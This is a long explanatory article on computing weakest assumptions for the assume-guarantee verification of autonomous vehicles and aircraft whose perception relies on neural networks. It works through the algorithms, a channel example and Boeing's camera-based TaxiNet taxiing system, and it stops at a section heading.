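# Worst-case assume-guarantee reasoning for autonomous systems that perceive through neural networks

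## Why is it hard to prove that a system steered by a neural network is safe?

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a technique from computer science for proving that a system made of several parts behaves correctly. An engineer proves that one part does its job under an assumption about the rest, then shows separately that the rest satisfies the assumption. This avoids having to analyse the whole system at once. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to vehicles and aircraft that find their position by camera. The part of these systems that is hard to analyse is a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical parameters learned from example images rather than written by a programmer. Their method analyses everything except the network, whose output is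 allowed to be arbitrarily wrong, and computes the least demanding condition on that output that keeps the system safe. This condition, called the weakest assumption, can then serve as a specification for the network, which normally has none.

### Four components in a loop

A system of this kind runs in a loop. The sensor, usually a camera, captures an image of the surroundings from the vehicle's true position. The perception network uses the image to estimate that position, for example "1.5 metres left of the centre line". The controller computes a steering command from the estimate, and the dynamics (the physics of the vehicle) determine how the command changes the true position. The camera then takes its next image from there. Păsăreanu and colleagues call the true states "actuals" and the network's outputs "estimates". Adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistants already work in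 much this way, though real vehicles often add radar, lidar or satellite positioning.

The controller receives only the network's estimate of the vehicle's state, not the actual state. A wrong estimate at one step changes where the vehicle is at the next, which changes the next image the network processes. A network's accuracy on test images therefore does not show whether the vehicle is safe. A network that misreads one image in ten may do no harm if its errors occur where the controller can correct for them, while a far more accurate network may steer the vehicle off the road because its few errors come in a row.

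Engineers usually look for such failures through simulation and field trials. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that these methods work on full-scale systems. However, no number of safe runs proves that the next one will be safe. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no run of the modelled system violates the property in question.

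### What stands in the way of a proof

The most obvious obstacle is the size of perception networks, which have millions or sometimes billions of parameters that a proof has to account for. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, existing tools for verifying neural networks scale only to networks of modest size, and their results cover only some of the possible inputs. It was also unclear how to use these partial results to prove anything about the vehicle.

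Even if the network were small, it would still be unclear what to prove. Nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a lane looks like from 1.5 metres to the left of its centre, the way a programmer can specify what a sorted list is. Developers train networks on labelled examples largely because they cannot write such a specification. Mitra and colleagues point out that it is easy to require instead that the estimate be close to the true distance, but a tool that examines only the network's inputs and outputs cannot check this, because the true distance is not part of the image. How close the estimate must be also depends on how sharply the controller steers and how the vehicle responds, and one cannot learn either from the network.

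Proof is also hard because the same position yields different images at noon, at dusk, in rain or through a dirty lens, and no equation gives all the images that a position can produce. A network may classify one image correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same, and its performance drops when conditions drift from those in its training data. Some researchers have modelled the camera geometrically for a given three-dimensional scene, but Păsăreanu and colleagues object that one such proof covers only a single scene and a single camera model.

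The controller and the dynamics are easier to analyze. They can be complicated too, but engineers have program code and equations for them, so established methods apply. One of these is model checking, in which a program explores every state that a finite model can reach. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore split the loop into two parts. M1 contains the conventional components, which are the controller and the dynamics. M2 is the perception side, which contains the network, the sensor and the effects of the surroundings on the sensor. Only actuals and estimates pass between the two parts.

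### States, traces and errors

The method models every component as a labelled transition system, a finite set of states joined by transitions labelled with action names. Formally, it is a tuple M = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀), where Q is the set of states, Σ is the alphabet of observable actions, δ ⊆ Q × (Σ ∪ {τ}) × Q is the set of transitions, and q₀ is the initial state. The symbol τ stands for an internal step that other components cannot observe.

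A toy car drives on a road with three positions: left, centre and right. Its controller has a waiting state and one state for each position estimate it can receive. The action est.left leads from the waiting state to the state "estimate was left", and cmd.right (steer right) leads back. Similarly, cmd.left follows est.right, and cmd.straight follows est.centre. The controller therefore has four states, six actions and six transitions.

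A trace is a sequence of observable actions that a system can perform from its initial state. The toy controller has the trace est.left, cmd.right, est.centre, cmd.straight. It has no trace that begins est.left, cmd.left, since it never steers left after that estimate.

Parallel composition, written ∥, joins two systems into one. An action in both alphabets happens in both systems at the same time, and any other action happens in one system while the other's state stays the same. The toy car's controller and dynamics share the three commands. If the car is at the centre, the composed system can perform est.left (the controller alone), then cmd.right (both together), then act.right (the dynamics alone), which leaves the car at the right edge. Păsăreanu and colleagues add one more shared action to their models so that the controller can't take a new estimate before the vehicle has moved. The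 toy car needs this action too, but the traces here omit it.

Each state of the composed system combines one state from each component, so two components with ten states each have up to a hundred joint states, and three have up to a thousand. In *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, Grumberg and Long (1994) give this "state explosion" as their reason for wanting to verify systems part by part. They were writing about circuits and protocols, long before researchers tried to include cameras in their models.

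The property to prove is a safety property, a term Abadi and Lamport (1994) use in *Open Systems in TLA* for a property that can become false only through a violation at some particular instant. "The car never leaves the road" is a safety property because any failure happens at the moment the car crosses the edge, but "the car eventually reaches the garage" is not, because the car might still arrive no matter how long it has been driving.

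A safety property P can be expressed as a transition system whose traces are the permitted ones. A system M satisfies P, written M ⊨ P, when every trace of M, with the actions outside P's alphabet deleted, is a trace of P. To check this automatically, the analyst adds an error state to P and directs every forbidden action into it. If the toy car is at the right edge and the command is cmd.right, the dynamics perform act.off, which leads to the error state. The car is safe if no trace of the composed system reaches that state.

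### The assume-guarantee rule

The conventional components rarely satisfy a safety property by themselves, since the controller acts on its input even when that input is wrong. One can instead hope to prove a conditional statement, written as a triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which is true when every system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies P. For transition systems, this reduces to A ∥ M ⊨ P, which can be checked by composing the assumption with M, as if it were another component, and showing that the error state is unreachable. If A is "true", the triple places no condition on the rest of the system and simply means M ⊨ P.

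The simplest rule for combining triples has two premises:

> If ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩.

The rule is sound. Composition can only remove behaviour from M2, so if M2 satisfies A on its own, M1 ∥ M2 also satisfies A. By the first premise, every system that contains M1 and satisfies A also satisfies P, so M1 ∥ M2 satisfies P.

For the toy car, let A be the condition that the network never reports "left" when the car is at the right edge, nor "right" when it is at the left edge. From the centre, any estimate moves the car by at most one position, so it stays on the road. At the right edge, A allows only the estimates "right", which brings the car back to the centre, and "centre", which keeps it where it is. The same is true at the left edge with the directions reversed, so the first premise holds. Of the nine possible pairs of actual and estimated position, A forbids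 two. Three of the others are correct readings, and four are mistakes that still leave the car on the road. No condition weaker than A would be enough, because either of the forbidden pairs puts the car off the road at once.

The rule is attractive because none of the steps so far required any knowledge of the network. The second premise, that a real camera and network never confuse the two edges, is still unproven, and proving it would involve every obstacle described above. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible and instead use the assumption mainly to test the network and monitor it in operation. Even so, the rule replaces the vague goal that the network should perceive accurately with a precise statement of what it must do.

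Assume-guarantee reasoning dates from the early 1980s, when computer scientists were looking for ways to reason about programs that run at the same time and interfere with one another. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) treated processes that communicate only by messages. They specified each process by a pair of assertions, modeled on the pre- and postconditions of ordinary program proofs, and used these specifications to prove properties of the network. Jones (1981), in *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference*, studied parallel tasks that change shared variables. His later article, *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), gives each program a "rely-condition", which states what its developer may assume about interference from outside, and a "guarantee-condition", which limits the interference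 the program may cause.

Jones had a practical objection to earlier proof methods, which required finished programs. Developers proved each component correct in isolation and then proved that the proofs did not interfere with each other. If that last step failed, it could expose a false assumption behind months of work. Jones wanted every stage of development to proceed from the written specification alone. This also makes sense for a perception network, because its developers would rather have the requirement before they train it. Jones acknowledged that he had so far applied his own method only to a narrow class of problems and that it did not yet handle deadlock. The triple comes from Amir Pnueli, in a paper that Grumberg and Long date to 1984, and they present the two-premise argument above as its typical use.

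The two-premise rule is not circular, even though the estimates depend on where the controller has brought the vehicle and the commands depend on the estimates. Its second premise requires M2 to satisfy A without relying on any guarantee from M1. Abadi and Lamport discuss a case that is circular, in which two processes each guarantee to leave their own variable unchanged as long as the other does the same. Neither variable ever changes, because the first process to change one would violate its guarantee before its assumption had failed. The argument fails if each process instead guarantees to set its variable to 1 eventually, provided the other does so too, because both can wait forever without violating their guarantees at any instant. Circular arguments of this sort can therefore work for safety properties and fail for others.

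### Perfect perception and worst-case perception

In this method, "worst case" applies only to perception errors. At every step, the network's estimate may take any value in its output range, whatever the true value is. Errors can be of any size within that range and occur in any order and with any frequency, and the analysis assigns them no probabilities. It assumes, however, that the controller and the dynamics behave exactly as their models prescribe. The analysis therefore covers fog, which degrades the image, but not ice, which makes the wheels slip, unless the model of the dynamics includes it. The models in the 2023 work are also discrete, with positions and angles divided into a finite number of intervals, so the proof applies to a simplified vehicle.

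Before they analyse the worst case, Păsăreanu and colleagues run an optimistic check, which assumes that every estimate equals the actual value. Any error it finds must lie in the controller, the dynamics or the interaction between them, so engineers can fix it without considering the network. If a programmer had swapped two commands in the toy controller, so that cmd.right followed est.right, a car that started at the right edge would leave the road even with perfect perception. But correct readings would keep a car that started at the centre there, and the check would never reach the faulty line. Their main example, an aircraft that taxis by camera, has a similar limitation. The model passes the optimistic check, but the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, so with perfect estimates it stays there. A pass from a single starting state is therefore rather weak evidence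 about the controller.

The pessimistic check lets the estimates vary freely, and the toy car fails it in two rounds: est.left, cmd.right, act.right, est.left, cmd.right, act.off. The car starts at the centre, and two false reports of "left" in a row put it off the road. The failure shows that some sequence of estimates leads to the error state, but a particular network might never make that pair of mistakes. A pass would hold for every network, every camera and all weather, so one can hardly be expected. The weakest assumption is more useful because it records exactly which sequences lead to the error state and which do not.

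Păsăreanu and colleagues concede that a well-trained network may do much better in practice than the worst case. They defend the worst-case approach because even accurate networks are vulnerable to deliberate attacks on their inputs, natural disturbances and shifts in the data, and a strong guarantee should hold under those conditions too. Other approaches replace the perception side with less pessimistic models. The survey by Mitra and colleagues describes probability distributions measured on a dataset, geometric models of the camera and scene, and generative networks that produce artificial camera images. These models let the analyst prove more about the vehicle, but only by trusting the dataset, scene model or image generator. The worst-case approach doesn't require that trust, but what it proves remains conditional until someone shows that the network meets the assumption.

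### How often researchers state what they assume about perception

Every safety proof for a machine with sensors depends on some condition of this kind, whether or not anyone writes it down. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined how often such conditions are written down. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, dated 2014 to 2024, on cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which software controls a physical process. Of these papers, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which means checks and safeguards during operation.

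They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive the categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. They first marked every passage that stated a guarantee or a condition for one, including conditions introduced by words such as "given" or "provided that". Then they developed 14 labels for assumptions and 9 for guarantees, refining the set until new passages fitted without further changes. Finally, they sorted the assumption labels into four broad groups. A passage could carry several labels, and they applied assumption labels 637 times in all.

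Sensing and perception together account for 8.5% of those labels, or about 54. Assumptions about modelling, such as that a mathematical abstraction accurately represents the machine, make up 53.8%. Safety is the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels. Li and colleagues found that perception makes up a smaller share of the conditions for safety than of those for feasibility (that a valid plan exists) or performance, even though missing an obstacle or misreading a lane can clearly make a machine unsafe. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare under every kind of guarantee, and the few they found mostly concerned properties fixed in training, such as a bound on how fast the output may change with the input.

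These counts come from a sample of papers and should be read with caution. Li and colleagues warn that their broadest label, for abstractions of the system, may have absorbed assumptions about sensing or perception. Their search terms probably favoured work on modelling and verification over work on perception, and papers may have omitted some assumptions because of page limits rather than oversight. Even so, labelling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between what safety depends on and what authors write down.

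Li and colleagues ask researchers to state the bounds on noise, delay, lost measurements and missed detections that their guarantees depend on, and to show how the results change when those bounds change. They also cite a 2021 paper in which Yang and Ozay state such a condition. Its safety guarantee holds only if the sensor loses measurements in a prescribed pattern, for example at most k in any m consecutive steps.

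## How is the weakest assumption computed?

You can find the toy car's weakest assumption by inspection, because only two pairs of position and estimate put the car off the road. A model with thousands of states requires an exact definition and an algorithm. Both come from NASA research on ordinary software components, done about two decades before Păsăreanu and colleagues applied them to perception networks.

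### The definition

Let M be a component, P a safety property and Σ an interface alphabet, the set of actions that the assumption may mention. The weakest assumption for M, P and Σ is a deterministic transition system A over Σ such that, for every component N that communicates with M only through Σ,

> M ∥ N ⊨ P if and only if N ⊨ A.

"Deterministic" means that A has no hidden steps and no state with two transitions for the same action, so each trace leads to a single state. A is sufficient because any component that satisfies it is safe to connect to M (the "if"), and necessary because every safe component satisfies it (the "only if"). For the toy car, "the network is always right" is sufficient but not necessary, since four kinds of mistake do no harm.

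Every other sufficient assumption is therefore at least as strict as A. Suppose B also guarantees P. Since B is itself a transition system, it can take the place of N, and M ∥ B satisfies P. By the definition of A, B then satisfies A, so A allows every trace that B allows.

Pasareanu points out in the lecture slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that if the two-premise rule is used with the weakest assumption and M2 fails it, the whole system violates P. Failing an arbitrary assumption may only mean that the assumption was too strict.

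### A derivation by hand

*Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) gives an algorithm that computes this assumption. Earlier model checkers tested a component against every possible environment and reported a failure if any environment could cause one. The 2002 algorithm determines whether the property holds in every environment, in no environment, or in exactly those environments that satisfy the assumption it returns. In the paper's worked example, a program shares a variable with its environment, and the assumption is that the environment holds a lock while it uses the variable.

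A year later, *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) introduced an example that is easier to work through by hand, a communication channel with two components. Input repeats the cycle input, send, ack, in which it takes in an item, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement. Output repeats the cycle send, output, ack. The property Order requires the actions input and output to alternate, starting with input. The task is to find the weakest assumption under which Input satisfies Order, without looking at Output.

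The interface alphabet is {send, output, ack}, because the action input is invisible to Output. Composing Input with the error form of Order gives six states besides the error state. The table labels each of these with a letter for the state of Input (R for ready, F for full, W for waiting) and a digit for the number of outputs still due.

| State | input (hidden) | send | output | ack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
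| R0 (start) | F1 | – | error | – |
| F1 | – | W1 | F0 | – |
| W1 | – | – | W0 | R1 |
| R1 | error | – | R0 | – |
| F0 | – | W0 | error | – |
| W0 | – | – | error | R0 |

In R1, Input has received an acknowledgement although an output is still due. It can take in another item at any moment, which breaks the alternation, and the environment cannot prevent this. The algorithm therefore merges R1 with the error state. After the merge, the action ack in W1 leads directly to the error state.

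The remaining system is still nondeterministic. At the start, Input may or may not have performed its hidden input, so the state is either R0 or F1, and the environment cannot observe which. The action output leads from R0 to the error state and from F1 to the harmless state F0, so the assumption has to forbid output here. The algorithm does this with the subset construction, a standard procedure that turns a nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one whose states are sets of the old states. Unlike the textbook version, the algorithm treats any set that contains the error state as the error state. The textbook version accepts a trace if at least one way of performing it succeeds, so it would have allowed an output before any input.

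Three sets are left. From {R0, F1}, send leads to {W1}. From {W1}, output leads to {W0}, and ack is an error. From {W0}, ack leads back to {R0, F1}, and output is an error. Some combinations are missing, such as a second send in {W1}, because Input never takes part in them. They are harmless, so the algorithm directs them to an extra sink state that allows every action. Once the error state is deleted, the assumption has four states. It requires the environment to answer each send with one output and then one ack, and it places no condition on traces that Input would never complete. This is the automaton that Cobleigh and colleagues give as the weakest assumption.

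The sink can make an assumption weaker than its users expect. Giannakopoulou and colleagues applied the method to the control software of K9, an experimental Mars rover. They expected to learn that other components must hold a lock whenever they access a certain variable, but the computed assumption was weaker. While a component holds the lock, no other component can change the variable, so the real system never produces a trace in which the component writes one value and then reads a different one. The assumption allows anything after such a trace.

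### The algorithm for perception

The 2023 algorithm of Păsăreanu and colleagues applies the same procedure to M1, the controller and the dynamics. It has five steps.

1. Compose M1 with the error form of P, and hide every action outside the interface alphabet. For the full assumption, the alphabet contains the actuals and the estimates, so only internal actions such as steering commands disappear. If they stayed visible, the assumption could restrict commands, which the perception side neither chooses nor observes.

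2. Propagate the error backwards over hidden steps and over actuals. When the toy car is at the right edge, the estimate est.left leads to a hidden cmd.right, then to act.off and the error state. The algorithm merges the state before act.off with the error, then the state before the command. It stops at est.left, which now leads directly from the right edge to the error.

3. Determinise, treating any set that contains the error as the error. Without this rule, the assumption would allow estimates that are safe only if the vehicle happens to respond in a favourable way.

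4. Add the sink, so that every state has a transition for every action. The second premise of the assume-guarantee rule examines the perception side in isolation, and an isolated camera could read any position at any time. It could read "left edge" just after the car had moved to the right, for example. Without the sink, such impossible readings would count as violations, and every real perception side would fail.

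5. Delete the error state and all transitions into it. What remains is an ordinary transition system whose traces are the permitted ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues also keep the version from before the sink is added, because its error transitions list the forbidden estimates.

For the toy car, the result is the same as the assumption found by inspection.

The main change from the 2002 algorithm is the treatment of actuals in step 2. The earlier algorithm propagates errors over hidden steps only, because it assumes that an environment can refuse any visible action. That is reasonable for software, where a shared action needs both participants and a program can refrain from entering a critical section. For the toy car, however, propagation would stop at the visible action act.off. The assumption would then allow est.left at the right edge but forbid the perception side from reading act.off afterwards,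 which is absurd because a camera can't keep the car on the road by failing to see it leave. Since the dynamics determine the actuals and the perception side controls only its estimates, the assumption has to block the estimate.

What appears to be an earlier draft of Păsăreanu and colleagues' 2023 paper has no propagation step. For hidden steps, this doesn't change the result, because the subset construction already groups each state with those it can reach through hidden steps. Separate propagation is needed only for actuals, and only in models where an actual leads into the error state. In their aircraft model, the last step into the error state is hidden, so both versions would give the same assumption.

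### A game between perception and plant

Giannakopoulou and colleagues compare the assumption to a game in which the system tries to reach the error state and the environment tries to prevent it. The assumption encodes all of the environment's winning strategies. In the perception version, one player is the plant (the controller and the dynamics), whose moves are the hidden steps and the actuals. The other player is perception, whose moves are the estimates. A position is lost for perception if the plant has even one move from it into the error state, so the algorithm propagates the error backwards over the plant's moves. The algorithm removes a bad estimate without marking the position as lost, because perception can choose another estimate.

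The comparison with solving a game fails where every available estimate is bad. For example, a car with momentum may already be sliding towards the edge so fast that no command can stop it. The usual way of solving a game would count this state as lost and also rule out the earlier estimate that led to it. The 2023 algorithm does not rule out that earlier estimate. It leaves a state in which the assumption allows no estimate, and the perception side satisfies the assumption there by producing none.

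This is consistent with the definition, since a safety property cannot fail while nothing happens, but a network that produces an estimate for every image cannot satisfy the property by doing nothing. Giannakopoulou and colleagues recommend checking a computed assumption for such cases. They write that if a component and its assumption together come to a standstill, something is probably wrong with the component.

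### Why the result is the weakest assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues state as a theorem that the algorithm returns the weakest assumption when the alphabet contains both actuals and estimates. Writing A for the full assumption, they claim that for every perception side M2,

> M2 ⊨ A if and only if M1 ∥ M2 ⊨ P.

The proof from left to right shows that A is sufficient. Suppose M2 satisfies A, but some run of the whole system violates P. Deleting everything from this run except the actuals and estimates leaves a sequence that M2 can perform, since M2 took part in the run. This sequence also leads to the error state in the automaton from step 3, which the algorithm built from all the runs of M1 that violate P. M2 can therefore perform a sequence that A forbids, which contradicts the supposition.

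The proof from right to left shows that A is necessary, and the new propagation rule complicates it. Suppose the whole system satisfies P, but M2 does not satisfy A. (The preprint has a misprint here. It assumes that the composed system does not satisfy P, which would leave nothing to contradict.) Then M2 can perform some sequence σ that leads to the error state of the automaton, which can happen in two ways.

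In one case, M1 can violate P while performing exactly σ on the interface. M1 and M2 can then perform σ together, because they agree on every shared action, so the whole system violates P. This is the argument from 2002. In the other case, M1 violates P only after one more actual, a, and σ leads to the error state because the algorithm propagated the error back over a. M1 can perform σ followed by a, but we still need to show that M2 can too.

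The proof now relies on the strict alternation of actuals and estimates. Since the algorithm does not propagate errors over estimates, σ must end in an estimate. M2's next interface action must then be to read an actual, and it has to read the one the dynamics produce, which is a. The two components can therefore perform the longer sequence together, so the whole system violates P after all.

The words "for every perception side" are therefore slightly too broad. Suppose a perception side reports "left" at the right edge and then does not take part in act.off. In the formal model, this blocks the action, so the car never leaves the road and P holds, even though the perception side violates A. The theorem is true of perception sides that read every actual and answer in turn. Any physical camera reads every actual, because it cannot stop the vehicle from moving. Whether the perception side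 answers in turn depends on its design. If a network skipped frames or issued two estimates in a row, engineers would have to model that explicitly and check the proof again.

### What a smaller alphabet costs

An assumption is the weakest only for its own alphabet. Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute an estimate-only assumption for vehicles that cannot observe their true state while they operate. They hide the actual values as well as the commands, which can make the assumption much stricter.

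Leaving out the actual positions loses little with the original toy car, because it starts at the centre and always responds to commands in the same way, so one can work out its position from the past estimates. Now suppose the road is slippery, and a command to steer left or right sometimes leaves the car where it was. The full assumption still forbids only the same two pairs. Without the actual positions, though, the car may be at the centre or at the right edge after one estimate of "left". A second "left" might put it off the road, so the estimate-only assumption forbids it. If the next estimate is "right" instead, the car may be in any of the three positions, and from then on the assumption allows only "centre".

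Next, suppose a gust of wind sometimes pushes the car one position sideways while it drives straight. The estimate-only assumption now permits at most two estimates and then none, because one can no longer tell from the estimates alone whether they are correct. A network that always reported the correct position would still keep the car on the road and would satisfy the full assumption.

In general, any perception side that satisfies the assumption over a smaller alphabet also satisfies the one over a larger alphabet. Satisfying the stricter, smaller-alphabet assumption makes the system safe, and the weaker, larger-alphabet assumption accepts every perception side that makes the system safe because it is necessary as well as sufficient for safety. The converse can fail because hiding actions makes different situations look alike, and an assumption has to forbid whatever is dangerous in any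 of them.

If the initial state merges with the error state, the assumption is empty. This happens in the channel example if the alphabet omits output, because the hidden output action can then lead from R0 to the error before any other action, and no condition on send and ack can prevent it. An empty assumption over the whole interface means that the component violates the property whatever its environment does, but over a smaller alphabet it may only mean that the alphabet omits an action the assumption needs.

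### How large the computation can become

Determinisation takes the most computation. A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, and in the worst case the number that the subset construction produces grows exponentially with n. For example, suppose a vehicle fails on an estimate of "right" only if the estimate exactly twenty steps earlier was "left". A nondeterministic model can branch at each "left" and count twenty steps from there, which takes about twenty states. A deterministic assumption can't branch, so its state must record which of the last twenty estimates were "left", and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities.

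Hiding the actuals therefore makes the assumption harder to compute as well as less permissive. When the assumption can refer to actuals, each reading reveals the vehicle's position, so the algorithm has little to track. Without them, it has to track every set of positions in which the vehicle might be.

Giannakopoulou and colleagues expected the worst case to be rare in practice, and their rover study gives some support for this. In one of its two analyses, the composed system had 524 states. Merging equivalent states reduced it to 9, error propagation to 7 and determinisation to 6, and adding the sink state gave an assumption with 7 states. They report that error propagation removed almost all the nondeterminism before determinisation began. The aircraft model also gave small assumptions, but two applications are weak evidence about vehicles with more complex dynamics.

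Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that state explosion can also affect the model of M1, before determinisation begins. If the computation becomes too large, they suggest grouping estimates that the controller treats alike, which shrinks the alphabet without changing the vehicle's behaviour.

### Learning the assumption instead

The direct algorithm returns nothing if it runs out of memory before finishing. Cobleigh and colleagues therefore proposed approximating the assumption step by step with L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown automaton from answers to two kinds of question about it. Their program answers both kinds by model checking.

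A membership query is a check of whether a given trace belongs to the weakest assumption. The program answers it by simulating the trace on M1 and checking whether the error state is reachable. L* records the answers in a table of trace beginnings and continuations. It treats two beginnings as the same state until it finds a continuation that is allowed after one but not the other. When the table is complete enough to define an automaton, L* proposes that automaton as a conjecture.

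The program then tests the conjecture against both premises of the assume-guarantee rule. If M1 can violate P under the conjectured assumption, the assumption is too weak, and L* receives the offending trace as a counterexample. Otherwise, the program checks whether M2 satisfies the assumption. If it does, the system satisfies P. If not, the program simulates M2's offending trace on M1. If the trace leads to a violation of P, the system is unsafe; otherwise, the assumption was too strict and L* has to weaken it.

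For the channel, the first conjecture allows any mixture of send and ack but no output. It fails because Input can then perform input, send, ack, input. The second conjecture has two states and allows output only directly after an unanswered send. Input satisfies Order under this assumption, and Output satisfies the assumption, which completes the proof even though the assumption is stricter than the weakest one. It rejects the harmless trace send, send, output, which Input never causes because it never sends twice in a row. When Cobleigh and colleagues replaced Output with a version that can accept several sends before producing an output, L* needed two more conjectures to reach the four-state assumption derived above.

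The procedure always terminates because each conjecture has more states than the one before, and every wrong conjecture has fewer states than the minimal automaton for the weakest assumption. If that automaton has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures. If L* reaches the weakest assumption, M1 passes by definition, and any trace on which M2 then fails is a real violation. If the alphabet has k actions and the longest counterexample has length m, the number of membership queries grows at most in proportion to kn² + n log m. This growth is moderate in n, but n can be exponential in the size of M1.

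On the K9 rover software, checking two components together meant searching 3,630 states and took about half a second. With learning, the largest search covered only 464 states, but the whole procedure took 8.6 seconds. Both components were available as finite models, and this method cannot check the second premise without such a model of M2. Cobleigh and colleagues mention a substitute for that check that needs only M1, in which a conformance tester generates sequences designed to expose any difference between the conjecture and the weakest assumption. If the computation stops early, the latest conjecture may still give developers some idea of what M1 requires, but it carries no guarantee until M1 is shown to satisfy the property under it.

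L* can also help find a suitable alphabet. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, start with the interface actions that the property itself mentions and add others only when a proof attempt fails because they are missing. In their example, a server lets two clients use a resource, but never both at once. With all eight interface actions, the assumption has eight states. The four actions for granting and cancelling a reservation are enough for the proof, and they reduce the assumption to three states.

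An alphabet that is too small produces false alarms. If it lacks the action by which client 2 cancels, the harmless sequence "grant to client 2, client 2 cancels, grant to client 1" appears as two grants in a row, as though both clients held the resource. The program detects false alarms by repeating the check with the complete interface. If the violation disappears, the program compares the two traces and adds actions in which they differ. Each round adds at least one action, so there can be no more rounds than actions in the interface. For a perception network, the same remedy works at design time but not on board, where the missing actions would report actual values that the vehicle cannot observe.

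Learning outperformed checking the whole system at once in some of the experiments in the 2008 article by Păsăreanu and colleagues, but not in others. For a model of Mars Exploration Rover software with six users competing for resources, the whole-system check exceeded the experiment's limits, while learning with alphabet refinement finished in 92 seconds and produced assumptions of at most 14 states. But for a model of a petrol station with five customers, the whole-system check took less than a second and learning took 47 seconds.

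## What does the assumption say for an aircraft that taxis by camera?

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied their algorithm to an experimental system that Boeing is developing to keep aircraft on the centre line of airport taxiways. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet turns each image into two numbers. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. The controller receives only these two numbers and steers the aircraft back towards the line.

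TaxiNet has 24 layers, including five convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in the image, and three dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), a companion study of the same system, reports the network's accuracy on 11,108 test images of 360 × 200 pixels. The average error was about 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading, but the worst-case analysis uses none of these figures.

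The industrial partner supplied two safety properties. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because any farther would put it off the taxiway. Its heading must also stay within 35 degrees of the line, because the aircraft would be hard to manoeuvre at a larger angle.

### Nine states and three commands

The algorithm needs a finite model, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divide position and heading into three intervals each. Positive numbers mean right.

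| Position | Metres from the line | Heading | Degrees from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (left) | −8 to −2.7 | ← (pointing left) | −35 to −11.67 |
| C (centre) | −2.7 to 2.7 | ↑ (pointing ahead) | −11.67 to 11.66 |
| R (right) | 2.7 to 8 | → (pointing right) | 11.66 to 35 |

A letter and an arrow name one of nine states. R→, for example, means that the aircraft is in the right-hand interval and points further right. The same nine names also label the estimates. TaxiNet's outputs always fall within the safe range, so no estimate places the aircraft off the taxiway.

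The controller has three commands, and each of them follows from three of the nine estimates.

| Command | Estimates that produce it |
|---|---|
| Turn right | L←, L↑, C← |
| Go straight | L→, C↑, R← |
| Turn left | C→, R↑, R→ |

The dynamics are just as simple. If the aircraft points ahead, going straight changes nothing, while turning left or right moves it one interval to that side and leaves it pointing that way. If it points right, going straight moves it one interval further right. Turning left points it ahead again without moving it sideways, and turning right takes its heading past 35 degrees, which is an error. The rules for an aircraft that points left are the mirror image. Moving outward from L or R is also an error because it takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

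Suppose the aircraft starts at C↑ and the network wrongly reports L↑. The controller turns right, and the aircraft ends up at R→. If the network then wrongly reports C↑, the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Two consecutive mistakes can therefore cause an accident, although a single mistake at the centre is never enough.

With correct estimates, the model recovers from any of the nine states in at most three steps. From R→, for example, it passes through R↑ and C← before returning to C↑. This is better evidence for the controller's logic than the optimistic check, which started only from C↑.

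### Which estimates the assumption forbids

Only seven of the nine states can occur before an error. The aircraft can turn to point right only by moving one interval to the right, so it can never be at L→ or, by symmetry, at R←. The table lists the seven states and the estimates that the full assumption forbids in each.

| Actual | Safe commands | Forbidden estimates | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| C↑ (start) | all three | none | 0 |
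| C→ | straight, left | L←, L↑, C← | 3 |
| C← | straight, right | C→, R↑, R→ | 3 |
| R↑ | straight, left | L←, L↑, C← | 3 |
| L↑ | straight, right | C→, R↑, R→ | 3 |
| R→ | left | L←, L↑, L→, C←, C↑, R← | 6 |
| L← | right | L→, C↑, C→, R←, R↑, R→ | 6 |

When the aircraft is in the centre and pointing ahead, any estimate is safe, because a single command can at most move it to an edge interval. At R→, only the three estimates that produce a left turn are safe. Pasareanu points out in her slides that the assumption never rules out a correct estimate.

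The assumption forbids 24 of the 7 × 9 = 63 pairs of actual and estimated values, a total that isn't in the paper but can be counted from the error transitions in its published automaton. Half of these 24 pairs would break the heading limit and half would put the aircraft off the taxiway. Requiring every estimate to be exactly right would forbid 56 pairs, so 32 of the 56 possible mistakes are harmless in this model. The difference matters for a network like TaxiNet, which identified the correct heading interval in only about 70% of the test images in the companion study.

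The automaton has 14 states before the algorithm adds the sink. In seven of them, one for each row of the table, an estimate comes next, and in the other seven an actual value does.

The estimate-only assumption is even smaller, with seven states. Hiding the actuals loses no information here because, as with the original toy car, the past estimates determine where the aircraft is. Some very poor networks satisfy the assumption. For example, a network that reported L→ for every image would satisfy it, because the controller would always steer straight and the modelled aircraft would never leave the centre line.

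### How the assumption grows with finer intervals

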